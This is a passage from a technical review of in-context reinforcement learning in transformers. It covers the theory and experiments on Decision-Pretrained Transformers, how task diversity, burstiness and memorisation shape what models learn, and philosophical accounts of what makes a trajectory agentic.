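up to logarithmic factors. The average regret per episode therefore shrinks as the number of episodes grows. The constant C is the largest ratio between how often a task occurs in the test and how often it occurred in training. If a test includes tasks that never occurred in training, no finite C exists and the guarantee disappears. The theorem is thus about task inference, and it offers no assurance about unfamiliar kinds of task.

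### Tests on unfamiliar tasks

The constant C indicates how unfamiliar a test is. In the reversed bandit, even-numbered arms had the reward in 5% of training cases and 95% of test cases. If nothing else changed, C would be 0.95 / 0.05, or 19.

Pure task inference could handle such a change. Suppose exactly one of the ten arms is good and pays 80% of the time, while the others pay 20% of the time. Based on training, a given even arm has a 1% chance of being the good one. Four payouts in a row from that arm raise the probability to 72%.

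The model that Laskin and colleagues tested had learned from UCB, which treats all arms alike. Because the formula collapses, the best predictor of UCB is UCB itself, whichever arms tend to be good. The model's success on reversed bandits is therefore also consistent with it having learned UCB, which is a general learning algorithm for bandits. But the test is too mild to show how far that ability extends.

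Lee and colleagues tested a DPT on tasks that their guarantee doesn't cover. They trained it on payouts with Gaussian noise of a fixed variance, then tested it with different variances and, separately, with payouts of only 0 or 1. The model still did well. It had never seen such tasks in training, so exact inference over the training family cannot explain the result. But comparing the arms' average payouts works with all of these kinds of noise, so the model needed no new strategy.

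Their experiment with linear bandits gives clearer evidence of task inference. Two unknown numbers determined the average payouts of all ten arms, so every pull gave information about the other arms. The training interactions came from a version of Thompson sampling that ignored this connection, but the DPT learned to exploit it. It did much better than the algorithm that produced its data, and nearly as well as LinUCB, which receives a description of the connection in advance. A rule that tracked each arm separately could not have done this. However, the connection was the same in every task, so the model could learn it once during training.

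Two variants of Dark Room test whether the agent can do more than return to where it earlier found a reward. In one, the goal is always in the same corner but the effects of the five actions are scrambled, so the agent must find out which action moves it where. Given 100 recorded steps, the DPT found the optimal policy for all 20 scramblings that Lee and colleagues had held out. The other variant has three possible tasks. The model trained on expert demonstrations of two, then received demonstrations of the same two at test time and pieced together a path that solved the third.

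Both results are evidence that the model does not merely retrace a rewarded route. But the tests are still close to the training tasks, because the scrambled actions are the same five moves in a new order and the new path combines parts of known ones.

### Do trained models match the theory?

Real models fit their training data only approximately. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues tested whether such models still behave like posterior samplers, using two conditions that any posterior sampler must satisfy.

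The first condition is that only the relevant evidence may affect the action probabilities. In the simplest bandits, this evidence is the number of pulls and the total payout for each arm. This rules out the sensitivity to order described earlier and any response to changes in individual payouts that preserve each arm's total. In one test, Chen and colleagues sorted the contexts by payout. In another, they replaced each arm's payouts with their average plus noise that cancelled out. They compared the model's action probabilities before and after the change in 5,000 bandits per test. The DPT failed every test, for all context lengths and all three types of bandit.

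The second condition, the martingale property, concerns the model's expectations about its own future choices:

E[π(a | Dₙ₊ₘ) | Dₙ] = π(a | Dₙ).

Here Dₙ is the context after n steps, and the model itself generates the next m steps. If an agent now gives arm A a probability of 60%, that probability may rise or fall after more pulls, but its average over the futures the agent expects must be 60%. If that average were 70%, the agent should already give the arm 70%.

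An ordinary DPT predicts only actions and cannot generate future rewards, so Chen and colleagues trained two variants that predict both. One learned from optimal actions and their rewards, and failed every martingale test. The other learned to continue histories generated by Thompson sampling, and failed all but two. In bandits with Gaussian noise, the second variant's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling even though its action probabilities differed, so good performance is weak evidence that a model does posterior sampling.

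Sensitivity to order explains only part of the failure. Chen and colleagues built a version of the DPT whose output cannot depend on the order of its context. It passed the sorting test by construction but still failed when they replaced the payouts. The corresponding version that predicts rewards also failed the martingale tests.

The results rule out exact posterior sampling but are less informative about how far the models depart from it. With 5,000 samples, a statistical test can detect very small deviations, so an extremely low p-value does not imply a large one. Sorted payouts are also unlike anything in the training data, which may well affect a network's output even though it would not affect an ideal reasoner's. This is less of a problem for the martingale tests, because the model generates the continuation itself, but each test used a single starting context. The models could still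 be approximating task inference well enough for these bandits.

### Inside trained models

Behaviour alone leaves the internal procedure uncertain, so some researchers have examined the networks directly. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From memories to maps*, trained small three-layer DPTs on two families of navigation tasks and analysed the best-performing model for each. One family used a 5×5 grid with a hidden reward, and the other used tree-shaped mazes. Every location had a new random code in each new task, so the model had to work out from its context how the locations were connected.

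The models usually needed only one or a few rewards in the context to perform well. In the grid, the model had learned to do more than retrace a rewarded path. It took shortcuts in more than 60% of test runs, compared with 2% for a chance policy, and often passed through locations that did not appear in its context.

Fang and Rajan trained simple linear decoders to read information from the network's internal activity, and blocked attention to selected parts of the context to see which parts the decision depended on. The evidence suggests that, in the grid, the model arranges the locations into a map, computes the direction from its current location to the reward, and moves that way.

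The model learned a different procedure in the tree maze. The test maze has 127 locations, and in all but six of them the best action is to go back towards the root or, at the reward, to stay. The other six are on the path from the root to the reward, where the agent must turn left or right. The model appears to mark the records of this path while it processes the context. When it chooses an action, it checks whether its current location is among the marked records, and if not, it heads for the root.

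Fang and Rajan found little sign of two standard reinforcement learning strategies. The first is value learning, in which an agent estimates how much future reward it can expect from each location. In the tree maze, the decoders could recover such estimates only within two or three steps of the reward, so the estimates could not guide the agent through the whole maze. The second is planning a route at decision time, which requires the agent to consult the locations along the way, but blocking access to those locations barely hurt performance. The model seems to do some of the computation that planning would require earlier, while it processes its context.

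These procedures support part of the shortcut objection. Each exploits the geometry of one family of tasks, and a model that heads in the direction of the reward would get stuck in a grid with walls. However, building a map from unfamiliar codes involves far more than returning to known coordinates. The study is a limited guide to in-context reinforcement learning because the models received finished records and never had to explore. It also provides no direct evidence about models trained on learning histories, which have a different target.

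### What theorists have proved

Theoretical work shows that transformers can in principle run general learning algorithms. Lin and colleagues construct transformers for two linear bandit algorithms, LinUCB and Thompson sampling. In the LinUCB construction, successive layers carry out the steps of a regression. For tasks with a finite number of states, they construct a transformer with 2H + 8 layers, where H is again the number of steps per episode. This transformer reproduces a slightly randomised version of UCB-VI, a near-optimal algorithm for exploring such tasks.

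Their performance guarantees assume that training finds the weights with the highest likelihood on the data and that the model uses a simplified form of attention. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* points out that the constructed weights are very complicated and that there is no evidence that training can find them.

That paper addresses the gap for temporal-difference learning, a basic method for estimating the value of a state, meaning the total reward to expect from it when later rewards count for less. After each step, the method corrects the estimate v(s) according to

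v(s) ← v(s) + α [r + γ v(s′) − v(s)],

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, α is the step size and γ is the discount on later rewards. With suitable weights, each layer of a transformer performs one round of these corrections on the states in its context. The remaining error is at most γᴸ times the largest value, where L is the number of layers. With γ = 0.9 and 30 layers, this is about 4%.

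The main theorem is that these weights are a global minimiser of the pretraining loss in the limit of infinitely many layers. This loss measures how far an average training step would move the weights, so the theorem shows that training would leave them in place on average. It does not show that training would reach them from elsewhere, or that they are the only global minimiser. The theorem assumes that attention is linear, that all layers share the same weights, that many of the weights are fixed at zero, and that the context lists every state with its reward and its expected successor.

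In 20 experimental runs with a 30-layer model and 20,000 random tasks per run, training produced the predicted weights with only mild noise. It did so even when the model learned from complete returns, without temporal-difference learning. On new tasks from the same distribution, the model's value estimates improved as the context grew. This is good evidence that training can produce a recognisable learning algorithm without any examples of that algorithm at work. The tasks, however, were chains of states and rewards without actions, so the model learned to make better predictions. To get better at choosing actions, it would also have to compare the values of the states they lead to.

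## How task variety, repetition and context affect what is learned

The regret guarantee for the Decision-Pretrained Transformer does not cover test tasks that were absent from training, but trained models sometimes handle them. Whether they do depends partly on properties of the data that have nothing to do with agents, such as the number of tasks and how often the same items recur. A set of regression problems can have these properties as easily as a set of learning histories. Most experiments on these properties have measured prediction, and only a few have involved choosing actions.

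### The number of distinct tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression. Each task is a hidden vector w of eight numbers, drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The model receives up to 16 examples, each with an input x and an output y = w·x plus noise, and predicts each output from the examples before it. The experimenters fixed a pool of M tasks before training, and every training sequence used one of these tasks with new inputs and noise.

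Two ideal solutions serve as yardsticks. The memorising solution averages the vectors in the pool, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. This is the mixture formula again, with the training tasks as sources, and it achieves the lowest possible training loss. The general solution is ridge regression, which is optimal when w can be any vector from the Gaussian distribution:

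ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where X contains the inputs so far, y the outputs, and I is the identity matrix.

The two solutions can give very different estimates on a new task. Suppose w is a single number, the pool contains only the slopes 1 and 3, and the new slope is 2.2. After ten examples at x = 1 with an average output of 2.2 and σ² = 0.25, ridge regression estimates the slope at 2.15. The memorising solution estimates 3.00, because 3 fits better than 1, and further examples only increase the probability it assigns to 3.

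The trained transformers behaved like the memorising solution and did poorly on new tasks when the pool held up to about 64 tasks, but moved towards ridge regression as the pool grew. Raventós and colleagues then increased the number of sequences per task and found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. The extra sequences made the model more like the memorising solution below this threshold and more like ridge regression above it, where it became nearly optimal on tasks it had never seen.

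This result limits what one can infer from the behaviour of an ideal predictor. The ideal predictor for a finite pool of regression tasks memorises those tasks, so these transformers could learn new tasks only because they did not reach the lowest possible training loss.

The threshold varies with the setup. It was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks for vectors of 8, 16 and 32 numbers, so it grew slowly compared with the space of possible tasks, which expands exponentially. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also lowered the threshold. Both effects suggest that a model generalises more readily when memorising is harder.

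*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) found a similar transition in image classification. Each task used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled by a random linear projection and the labels permuted. A transformer received a series of labelled images and predicted the label of the next image. When trained on few tasks, it memorised them and did not improve within a sequence. With more tasks, it improved within a sequence, but only on tasks from training. It began to learn unseen tasks once it had trained on at least 8,192 tasks.

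The learned procedure also worked on other kinds of image, though with limited accuracy. After 99 examples, a model trained on digits classified pictures of clothing with 62% accuracy, compared with 51% for a network trained by gradient descent on the same examples. On CIFAR10, a set of photographs in ten classes, it reached only 19%.

### Bursty repetition and rare items

Data is bursty when an item tends to appear several times in quick succession and then not for a long time, as a name does in a newspaper archive. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) varied burstiness using Omniglot, a dataset of 1,623 handwritten characters. Each sequence contained eight labelled images and a final image whose label the model had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could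 either store the labels in its weights or copy the label of a matching image in the context.

In a bursty sequence, the final character and one other character each appeared three times among the eight images. In the remaining sequences, all the images were random. Chan and colleagues then tested the model on two new characters with randomly assigned labels, so only the context revealed the answer. Training on a higher share of bursty sequences improved the model's performance on this test and weakened its memory of the fixed labels. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same two effects. Burstiness and a large number of characters were both necessary for good performance on the test.

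Skewed frequencies have a different effect. In a Zipfian distribution, the frequency of the item with rank r is proportional to 1/r^α. When all character classes were equally common (α = 0), the model learned from context but did not memorise labels. At α = 1, close to the value for words in natural languages, it did both, though its in-context learning was no stronger than at α = 0. The ten most common of the experiment's 12,800 classes then account for about 29% of draws, which is enough repetition to memorise them, while thousands of others remain rare. With still more skew, in-context learning declined.

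Recurrent networks of the same size never exceeded chance on the test with new characters. However, the recurrent network that Duan and colleagues trained directly on repeated episodes did learn in context, so recurrent networks are capable of it.

These results all concern prediction. Data for in-context reinforcement learning is usually bursty already, because each sequence comes from a single task. Chan and colleagues point out that designers of reinforcement learning environments generally make tasks equally common, and suggest that this may be a missed opportunity.

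### Tasks that a single observation does not reveal

A model gains little from using its context if the current observation already determines the answer. Kirsch and colleagues showed this with a network that received one scrambled image at a time and no examples. The number of training tasks it could fit grew roughly in proportion to its size, but it never generalised to new ones. With few enough tasks, the network can apparently recall a memorised answer from the scrambled image alone.

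Chan and colleagues made memorised answers less useful by giving each character several possible labels. The label varied between sequences but stayed the same within one, so a model that had memorised the options still needed the context to choose among them. In-context learning grew stronger as the number of labels per character increased, and it tended to grow stronger when images of the same character varied more.

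Benchmarks for acting, such as Dark Room, hide the task by design, so they cannot show how much hiding it contributes to in-context reinforcement learning. Measuring that would require training the same model on the same tasks, with the goal visible in some datasets and hidden in others.

A model also needs enough memory to hold the evidence. Kirsch and colleagues compared several architectures and found that the amount of memory available during the test predicted performance better than the number of parameters did. Similarly, Laskin and colleagues' model, which chose actions, needed a context of two to four episodes.

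Hiding the task can make training harder. In one experiment by Kirsch and colleagues, the loss barely changed for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. Using the same label permutation for part of each batch removed this delay. A little data that the model can memorise seems to help it start learning, and it still generalises afterwards.

### Losing in-context learning during long training

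In-context learning can also disappear as training continues. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained models on data where they could find the right answer either from the context or from memorised labels. In-context learning emerged first, then gave way to memorisation while the training loss kept falling, so an experimenter watching only the loss would miss the decline.

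One way to prevent this is to make memorisation impossible. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) used a new labelling rule for every context, or about 410 million rules over 200,000 training batches, far too many for the model to store.

What a model learns from a finite pool of tasks depends on the pool's size. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in sequences from K randomly drawn Markov chains. Each chain had ten states, with the next state depending only on the current one, and the sequences contained no actions or rewards. The researchers found one threshold for K and evidence of a second, higher one. Below the first, the model memorised the chains and never learned to estimate a new chain's transitions from the context. Between the two, it learned to do this but later lost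 the ability as it memorised the chains. The researchers hypothesise that above the second threshold, the model would keep generalising indefinitely.

Gibson and colleagues infer the upper threshold, K₂, from the length of the generalising phase, which increased with K roughly in proportion to 1/(K₂ − K)², so halving the distance between K and K₂ made the phase about four times as long. They attribute this threshold to the network's limited capacity to store and retrieve the chains.

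Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, instead explain generalisation as a stage in learning to memorise. They analysed kernel regression, a method with fixed features whose learning they could predict mathematically, on the regression problem from Raventós and colleagues. With only 16 training tasks, it first learned the average task, then came close to ridge regression, and finally memorised the training tasks. The memorising solution can be written as a sum of polynomial terms. The terms up to degree three approximate ridge regression, and the higher ones, which the method learns later, pull its estimates towards the nearest training task.

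The higher terms depend on fine statistical details that distinguish the task pool from an ideal Gaussian distribution. When Turnbull and Simon removed those details while keeping the number of tasks the same, transformers took much longer to memorise. They conclude that the tasks' closeness to Gaussian matters, rather than their number. The two are related, because a larger random sample usually resembles its source distribution more closely.

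Raventós and colleagues had argued that underfitting was not the whole explanation, because training a small transformer four times longer did not move the threshold. The disagreement may partly reflect the choice of model. Kernel regression will eventually memorise any finite pool given enough data, whereas a transformer of fixed size may lack the capacity. Either way, a larger and less idiosyncratic pool delays memorisation.

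When models are trained to act, how much the training favours memorisation should also depend on the prediction target. Memorising the training tasks can lower the loss of a model that predicts the optimal action. Information about the task doesn't help a model predict a source algorithm's actions from its complete history, so algorithm distillation should be less prone to this kind of memorisation, though real contexts usually omit part of the history.

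### N-gram attention heads

In the Markov chain experiments, the generalising transformers relied on an induction head, a circuit that searches the context for earlier occurrences of the current state and retrieves what came next. In *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024) built a similar operation into a model for algorithm distillation, so it did not have to develop during training. The added head attends only to places in the context where the current n-gram, a run of n consecutive entries, occurred before. In Dark Room, it can find earlier visits to the same cell, and the rest of the network can use the associated actions and rewards. Camera images rarely match exactly, so for 3D environments the researchers first converted each image into a small grid of codes and compared those.

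In Key-to-Door, the modified model became nearly optimal with 100 training goals and up to 27 times less data than the original method, while ordinary algorithm distillation stalled at a lower return on the same small dataset. In Dark Room, with 60 training goals and 1,000 histories, a random search took just over 20 attempts to find settings that made the modified model near-optimal, compared with more than 400 for the ordinary version. Neither version generalised from 10 goals, so the head reduced the need for task variety but did not remove it.

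Zisman and colleagues motivate the method partly by the instability of in-context learning. Their results show that the head helps in-context learning appear. Because their training runs lasted at most 10,000 steps, the results don't show that the head prevents in-context learning from being lost during long training.

### Randomly generated decision problems

Testing these ideas on agents requires many different decision problems. *Procedural generation of meta-reinforcement learning tasks* (2023) noted that the literature contained few families of such tasks and proposed generating new ones automatically. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) did this at a much larger scale in *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*. They argue that existing benchmarks mostly vary superficial details, such as textures or goals, and leave the rules of the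 environment unchanged.

The AnyMDP generator randomises both the effects of actions and the rewards. Purely random problems tend to be easy, so it also imposes a hidden ranking on the states. The highest-ranked states are the most valuable, but an agent can climb only a few ranks at a time, and random actions mostly move it back down. The chance of reaching a state by acting randomly falls exponentially with its rank, so the agent has to build on what it has already discovered.

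Wang and colleagues trained a model called OmniRL on 512,000 sequences of 12,000 steps each, about 6 billion steps in total. The problems had 16 to 128 states and five actions. Seven kinds of policy, from short-sighted to optimal, generated the recorded actions, but the model was trained to predict the optimal action at every step. Its targets were therefore strongly selected for reward, as in the Decision-Pretrained Transformer.

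The tests of the frozen model used new random problems and familiar benchmarks that were absent from its training data. In the following table, 0% is the return of a random policy and 100% is that of an optimal one. Brackets show the number of steps needed to get within 1% of the best result. PPO and Q-learning, another standard algorithm, learned each task from scratch.

| Environment | OmniRL | Q-learning | PPO |
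|---|---|---|---|
| Random problems, 16 states | 95.3% (2,000) | 92.0% (297,000) | 90.6% (476,000) |
| Random problems, 128 states | 80.2% (36,300) | 73.2% (1.8 million) | 49.0% (1.3 million) |
| Dark Room, 10×10 | 91.7% (2,800) | 89% (31,100) | 92.3% (15,700) |
| FrozenLake, a grid with slippery ice | 79.5% (7,700) | 96% (208,000) | 95.6% (73,600) |
| Five-armed bandits | 82.5% (103) | 92.1% (100) | 95.6% (1,200) |

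The Dark Room result is stronger evidence of general learning than earlier results, because the model had never trained on a room and had to discover even what its moves did. Still, a 10×10 room is a decision problem with 100 states and five actions, which is within the range of sizes OmniRL trained on. Wang and colleagues also found that the model needed suitably adjusted rewards to work well.

The type of random problem used in training also mattered. A version of OmniRL trained on problems from an older generator, Garnet, scored 99.0% on small Garnet problems and 75.6% in Dark Room, but only 47.8% on AnyMDP problems with 16 states.

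To isolate the effect of the number of tasks, Wang and colleagues trained four models on 128,000 sequences each. They measured gain as the percentage by which the loss on the optimal action fell as the context grew. A gain of 80% means the loss fell to a fifth of its initial value.

| Training tasks | Best gain on unseen tasks | Training iteration of best gain | Context steps for 80% gain on seen tasks |
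|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.9% | 2,000 | 880 |
| 1,000 | 38.0% | 14,000 | Not reached |
| 10,000 | 84.4% | 72,000 | 2,400 |
| 128,000 | At least 84.8% | 80,000 or later | 5,200 |

With up to 10,000 tasks, performance on unseen tasks peaked and then declined while performance on seen tasks kept improving. Singh and colleagues found the same pattern in prediction. The model trained on 128,000 tasks was still at its best when training ended, so it might have declined later. Because the total number of sequences was fixed, models with more tasks had fewer sequences per task, from 1,280 down to 1, so the experiment does not separate variety from repetition. It also measured how well the models predicted good actions, not the return they earned, although Wang and colleagues report that the two followed the same trend in their main experiment.

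More general models adapted more slowly, even on tasks they had seen. According to Gibson and colleagues, this should happen because recognising one of a few known chains takes less evidence than estimating a new one. A short test can therefore favour a model that has memorised its tasks.

A short context may also have limited the models trained on XLand-100B, Nikulin and colleagues' dataset of nearly 30,000 tasks. The dataset contains 100 billion steps, about 16 times as many as OmniRL's training data, but the longest context any of the models had was 4,096 steps. The most general of Wang and colleagues' four models needed 5,100 steps for an 80% gain on unseen tasks. This comparison is only suggestive because the environments differ so much.

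### A prior over environments

The distribution of training tasks acts as a prior because it determines which tasks the model treats as likely before it has any evidence. Zighem and Vie (*Position*, June 2026) argue that reinforcement learning lacks a good prior of this kind. They point to models for tabular data, which train on synthetic tables and then make predictions for real ones. A comparable prior over environments would have to take little compute to sample, be broad enough to cover the intended uses, and have enough structure to teach useful regularities. They criticize in-context reinforcement learning researchers for mostly choosing task families by hand without asking which distribution would make training most useful.

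AnyMDP is at least a partial counterexample, since Wang and colleagues deliberately designed its distribution and compared it with another. *Learning In-Context Decision Making with Synthetic MDPs*, an earlier workshop paper, also trained agents only on data from simple random processes and found them comparable to agents trained on real environments. Its eight families of data included Markov chains, but the overall comparison does not show that chains alone, without actions, would be enough.

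Zighem and Vie's prior generates problems with two to a few dozen states, usually arranged so that actions lead to nearby states, as in a chain or a grid. The problems vary in how random the transitions are and how sparse the rewards are. The model receives a table instead of the sequence of past steps. Each row covers one combination of state and action, and contains the number of tries, the average reward and the observed frequencies of the next states. For a 5×5 grid with four actions, the table has 100 rows and 27 columns however long the agent has explored. Because the table does not record the order of past steps, that order cannot affect the output. This removes sensitivity to order, one of the faults that Chen and colleagues found in the Decision-Pretrained Transformer.

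The model learned to recover the optimal policy from this table. On a 5×5 grid, it took a median of 6 episodes to converge, compared with 53 for UCB-VI and 1,205 for Q-learning. On FrozenLake, the figures were 27, 46 and 1,014. These problems are small and the prior already includes grids, so the results show the value of a suitable prior more than an ability to handle unfamiliar worlds. The table also works only if the agent can observe the full state and the number of states is small.

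*ICR-RL* (2025) does not train on decision problems. It uses a general-purpose regression model, pretrained without any reinforcement learning trajectories, inside a reinforcement learning method. The model only makes predictions, which the method uses to choose actions.

| Property | Evidence for prediction | Evidence for action | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many distinct tasks | Thresholds in regression (Raventós and colleagues), images (Kirsch and colleagues) and Markov chains (Gibson and colleagues) | Large gains between 1,000 and 10,000 tasks (Wang and colleagues); 10 goals too few (Zisman and colleagues) | Strong for prediction, moderate for action |
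| A suitable distribution of tasks | Removing fine details of the task pool delays memorisation (Turnbull and Simon) | AnyMDP transfers better than Garnet (Wang and colleagues) | Moderate for both |
| Bursty repetition | More in-context learning (Chan and colleagues) | Present in the data but not varied | Moderate for prediction, untested for action |
| Skewed frequencies | In-context learning and memorised labels coexist (Chan and colleagues) | None | Limited for prediction, untested for action |
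| Task hidden from a single observation | Several labels per item increase in-context learning (Chan and colleagues) | Built into benchmarks but not varied | Moderate for prediction, indirect for action |
| Sufficient memory or context | Memory size predicts performance (Kirsch and colleagues) | Two to four episodes needed in a grid world; longer adaptation with more tasks (Wang and colleagues) | Moderate for both |
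| Training that stops before memorisation | In-context learning appears and then fades (Singh and colleagues) | Same pattern with up to 10,000 tasks, measured by loss (Wang and colleagues) | Strong for prediction, moderate for action |

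## What makes a trajectory non-agentic

Task variety, repetition and long contexts can all occur in data that no agent produced. Whether such data could be enough for in-context reinforcement learning depends partly on what counts as an agent. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agentic AI systems, notes that no definition is widely accepted. In the usual reinforcement learning sense, even a coin that picks left or right is an agent. That sense is too loose for sorting training data, because it puts a random walk through Dark Room in the same category as the history of an agent that learns to find the goal.

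### Three questions

A more useful definition starts from three questions about the process that produced a trajectory.

*Is there an action variable?* An action variable affects what happens next and is set by a separate decision rule, meaning one that could be replaced without changing the rest of the process. In Dark Room, a trained model can replace the rule that chooses the walker's moves, and the room works as before. A planet's orbit has no such rule to replace. Deleting the actions from a record does not remove the action variable from the process, because the remaining positions still reflect the walker's choices.

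An actor's choices depend on reward if moving the reward would change how likely the actor is to take each action in a given situation. The change can happen during the record, as when a learning agent collects rewards in a new place, or beforehand, through the training or design that produced the actor. Reward here means any outcome the actor might favour, even one the record leaves out.

*Does some score rise over the record?* The researcher has to choose the score in advance, because something rises in every record, even if it is only the number of steps. For an agent in Dark Room, the obvious score is the return per episode.

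A trajectory is non-agentic if the process behind it has no action variable, or if it has one but the choices do not depend on reward. Scores can rise without an agent, so the definition does not depend on whether the score rises.

The definition concerns the process that generated a trajectory because the recorded steps alone may not show whether an agent produced them. Suppose a walker in Dark Room picks one of the five actions at random at each step. The chance that its first eight steps follow a shortest path to a given corner is 70 in 390,625, or about 1 in 5,600. Ten thousand random episodes would probably include such a walk, and those eight steps would be indistinguishable from an expert's.

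| Kind of trajectory | Action variable | Choices depend on reward | Score rises | Non-agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fixed expert | Yes | Yes, through training or design | No, it is high throughout | No |
| Random actor | Yes | No | Only by chance | Yes |
| Passive dynamics, such as an orbit | No | No choices | Depends on the score | Yes |
| Improvement without an agent | None, as usually described | No choices | Yes | Yes |

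Natural selection, gradient descent and simulated annealing all improve a score without an agent. In natural selection, variants that leave more offspring become more common. Gradient descent repeatedly shifts a network's weights in the direction that lowers its loss. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a candidate solution and keeps every improvement. If a change makes the solution worse by Δ, the algorithm still keeps it with probability exp(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T falls over time. With Δ = 1, that probability is 37% at T = 1 and less than 1% at T = 0.2.

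### Agency as a useful explanation

Other accounts of agency would define the boundary differently. The philosopher Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, ties agency to successful prediction. An observer who adopts what Dennett calls the intentional stance treats a system as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. The observer could instead predict from the laws of physics or the system's design. Dennett holds that if the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour reliably and extensively, the system really has beliefs and desires.

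Chess suits this account well because knowing that a player wants to win rules out most legal moves, even if it rarely leaves only one. Dennett points out that a typical position offers many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen sensible ones.

Dennett also considers a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The stance correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but Dennett excludes this case because everyone already knew that. Lightning is harder to exclude. An electrician told Dennett that lightning "wants" the best path to ground, and that one can protect a water pump by giving the lightning a better path. Dennett accepts that the stance works at least a little in such cases, which would make some passive dynamics slightly agentic.

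*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a further condition, which it calls unity. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and no single physiological explanation covers just those behaviours. The behaviours share the goal of getting food. Lightning would fail this condition, because the same physics explains every strike.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the comparison of explanations into a calculation. A device maps inputs directly to outputs, while an agent acts to achieve a goal. If both explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

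P(agent | record) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

where each M is the probability that one family of explanations assigns to the recorded actions. Orseau and colleagues tested this in a grid with four coloured balloons. Their devices chose each move from the previous move and the contents of the cell ahead. Their agents headed for a balloon but sometimes made mistakes.

A direct route to a balloon favoured the agent explanation by about 940 to 1. A poor route, which took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough, also favoured the agent explanation, because the device explanation fitted it even less well. Running in circles and following walls clearly favoured the device explanation.

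After 100 random moves, the probability of a device was 92%. This probability compares the device explanation only with the agent explanation, so it can be high even when neither captures any pattern in the moves. Here, the negative log probability of the moves was 141.6 for a device and 144.1 for an agent, both worse than the 138.6 obtained by giving each of the four moves a probability of 25%.

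The result also depends on which kinds of agents the observer considers possible. In another record, the system approached one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The observer clearly favoured the agent explanation if agents could change goals, but would have favoured the device explanation otherwise. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) adds that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grids.

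*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree instead of classifying systems as agents or devices. It fits a model of noisy goal pursuit to a system's choices and scores how much better that model predicts them than uniform guessing does. A mouse that chooses between two directions and moves towards cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. The score is also 0 if the choices cannot affect the goal. Computing the score requires running different policies in the environment, so a dataset of trajectories is not enough.

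Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that if the grid contains no cheese, the measure cannot separate a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that is wandering. It is also unclear whether the mouse wants this particular cheese, any cheese or just an end to its hunger. They conclude that such a measure shows how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. This is a serious problem for inferring a mouse's goals, but it matters less for sorting training data, where the question is whether the actions depend on a reward that the experimenter has already specified.

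### Agency as adaptation

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The paper argues that accounts based on observed behaviour may mistake other systems for agents. For example, a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe does exactly what an agent trying to stop the water would do. The rock is not an agent under the paper's definition because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

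The main example is a mouse on ice between two squares. It slides in the direction it chose 75% of the time and in the opposite direction otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn of this, it should start choosing left. A passive record cannot show whether the mouse is an agent, because the test requires changing the world and watching for a response.

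Kenton and colleagues apply the same test to a thermostat whose heater has been rewired to cool the room. The thermostat keeps switching the heater on when the room is cold, so it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a policy trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen is generally not an agent, but the training process is. A fixed expert's dependence on reward therefore comes from the process that made it, which is why the definition of non-agentic trajectories takes training and design into account.

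The remark about frozen policies does not apply to models that learn in context. For example, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer adapted to scrambled moves in Dark Room.

The adaptation test also appears to count natural selection and gradient descent as agents. Different traits would spread if they helped organisms reproduce, and gradient descent would move the weights elsewhere if the loss function changed. There is some case for counting them, since Kenton and colleagues observe that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. For the question about training data, however, the test would group records of evolution with records of learning agents, although only the records of learning agents contain an actor's choices for a model to imitate.

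Stricter accounts have the opposite problem. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on the adaptation test and requires a system to generate actions, model outcomes and adapt. According to *Active Inference* (2026), agency implies intentional action, in which beliefs and desires cause the agent's actions through a model of the world. A3C and DQN, the source algorithms that Laskin and colleagues used for navigation, learn no explicit model of their environment, so they might not qualify as agents. If they don't, algorithm distillation already shows that non-agentic data can produce in-context reinforcement learning, but only because the definition of agency has changed.

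### The choice of frame

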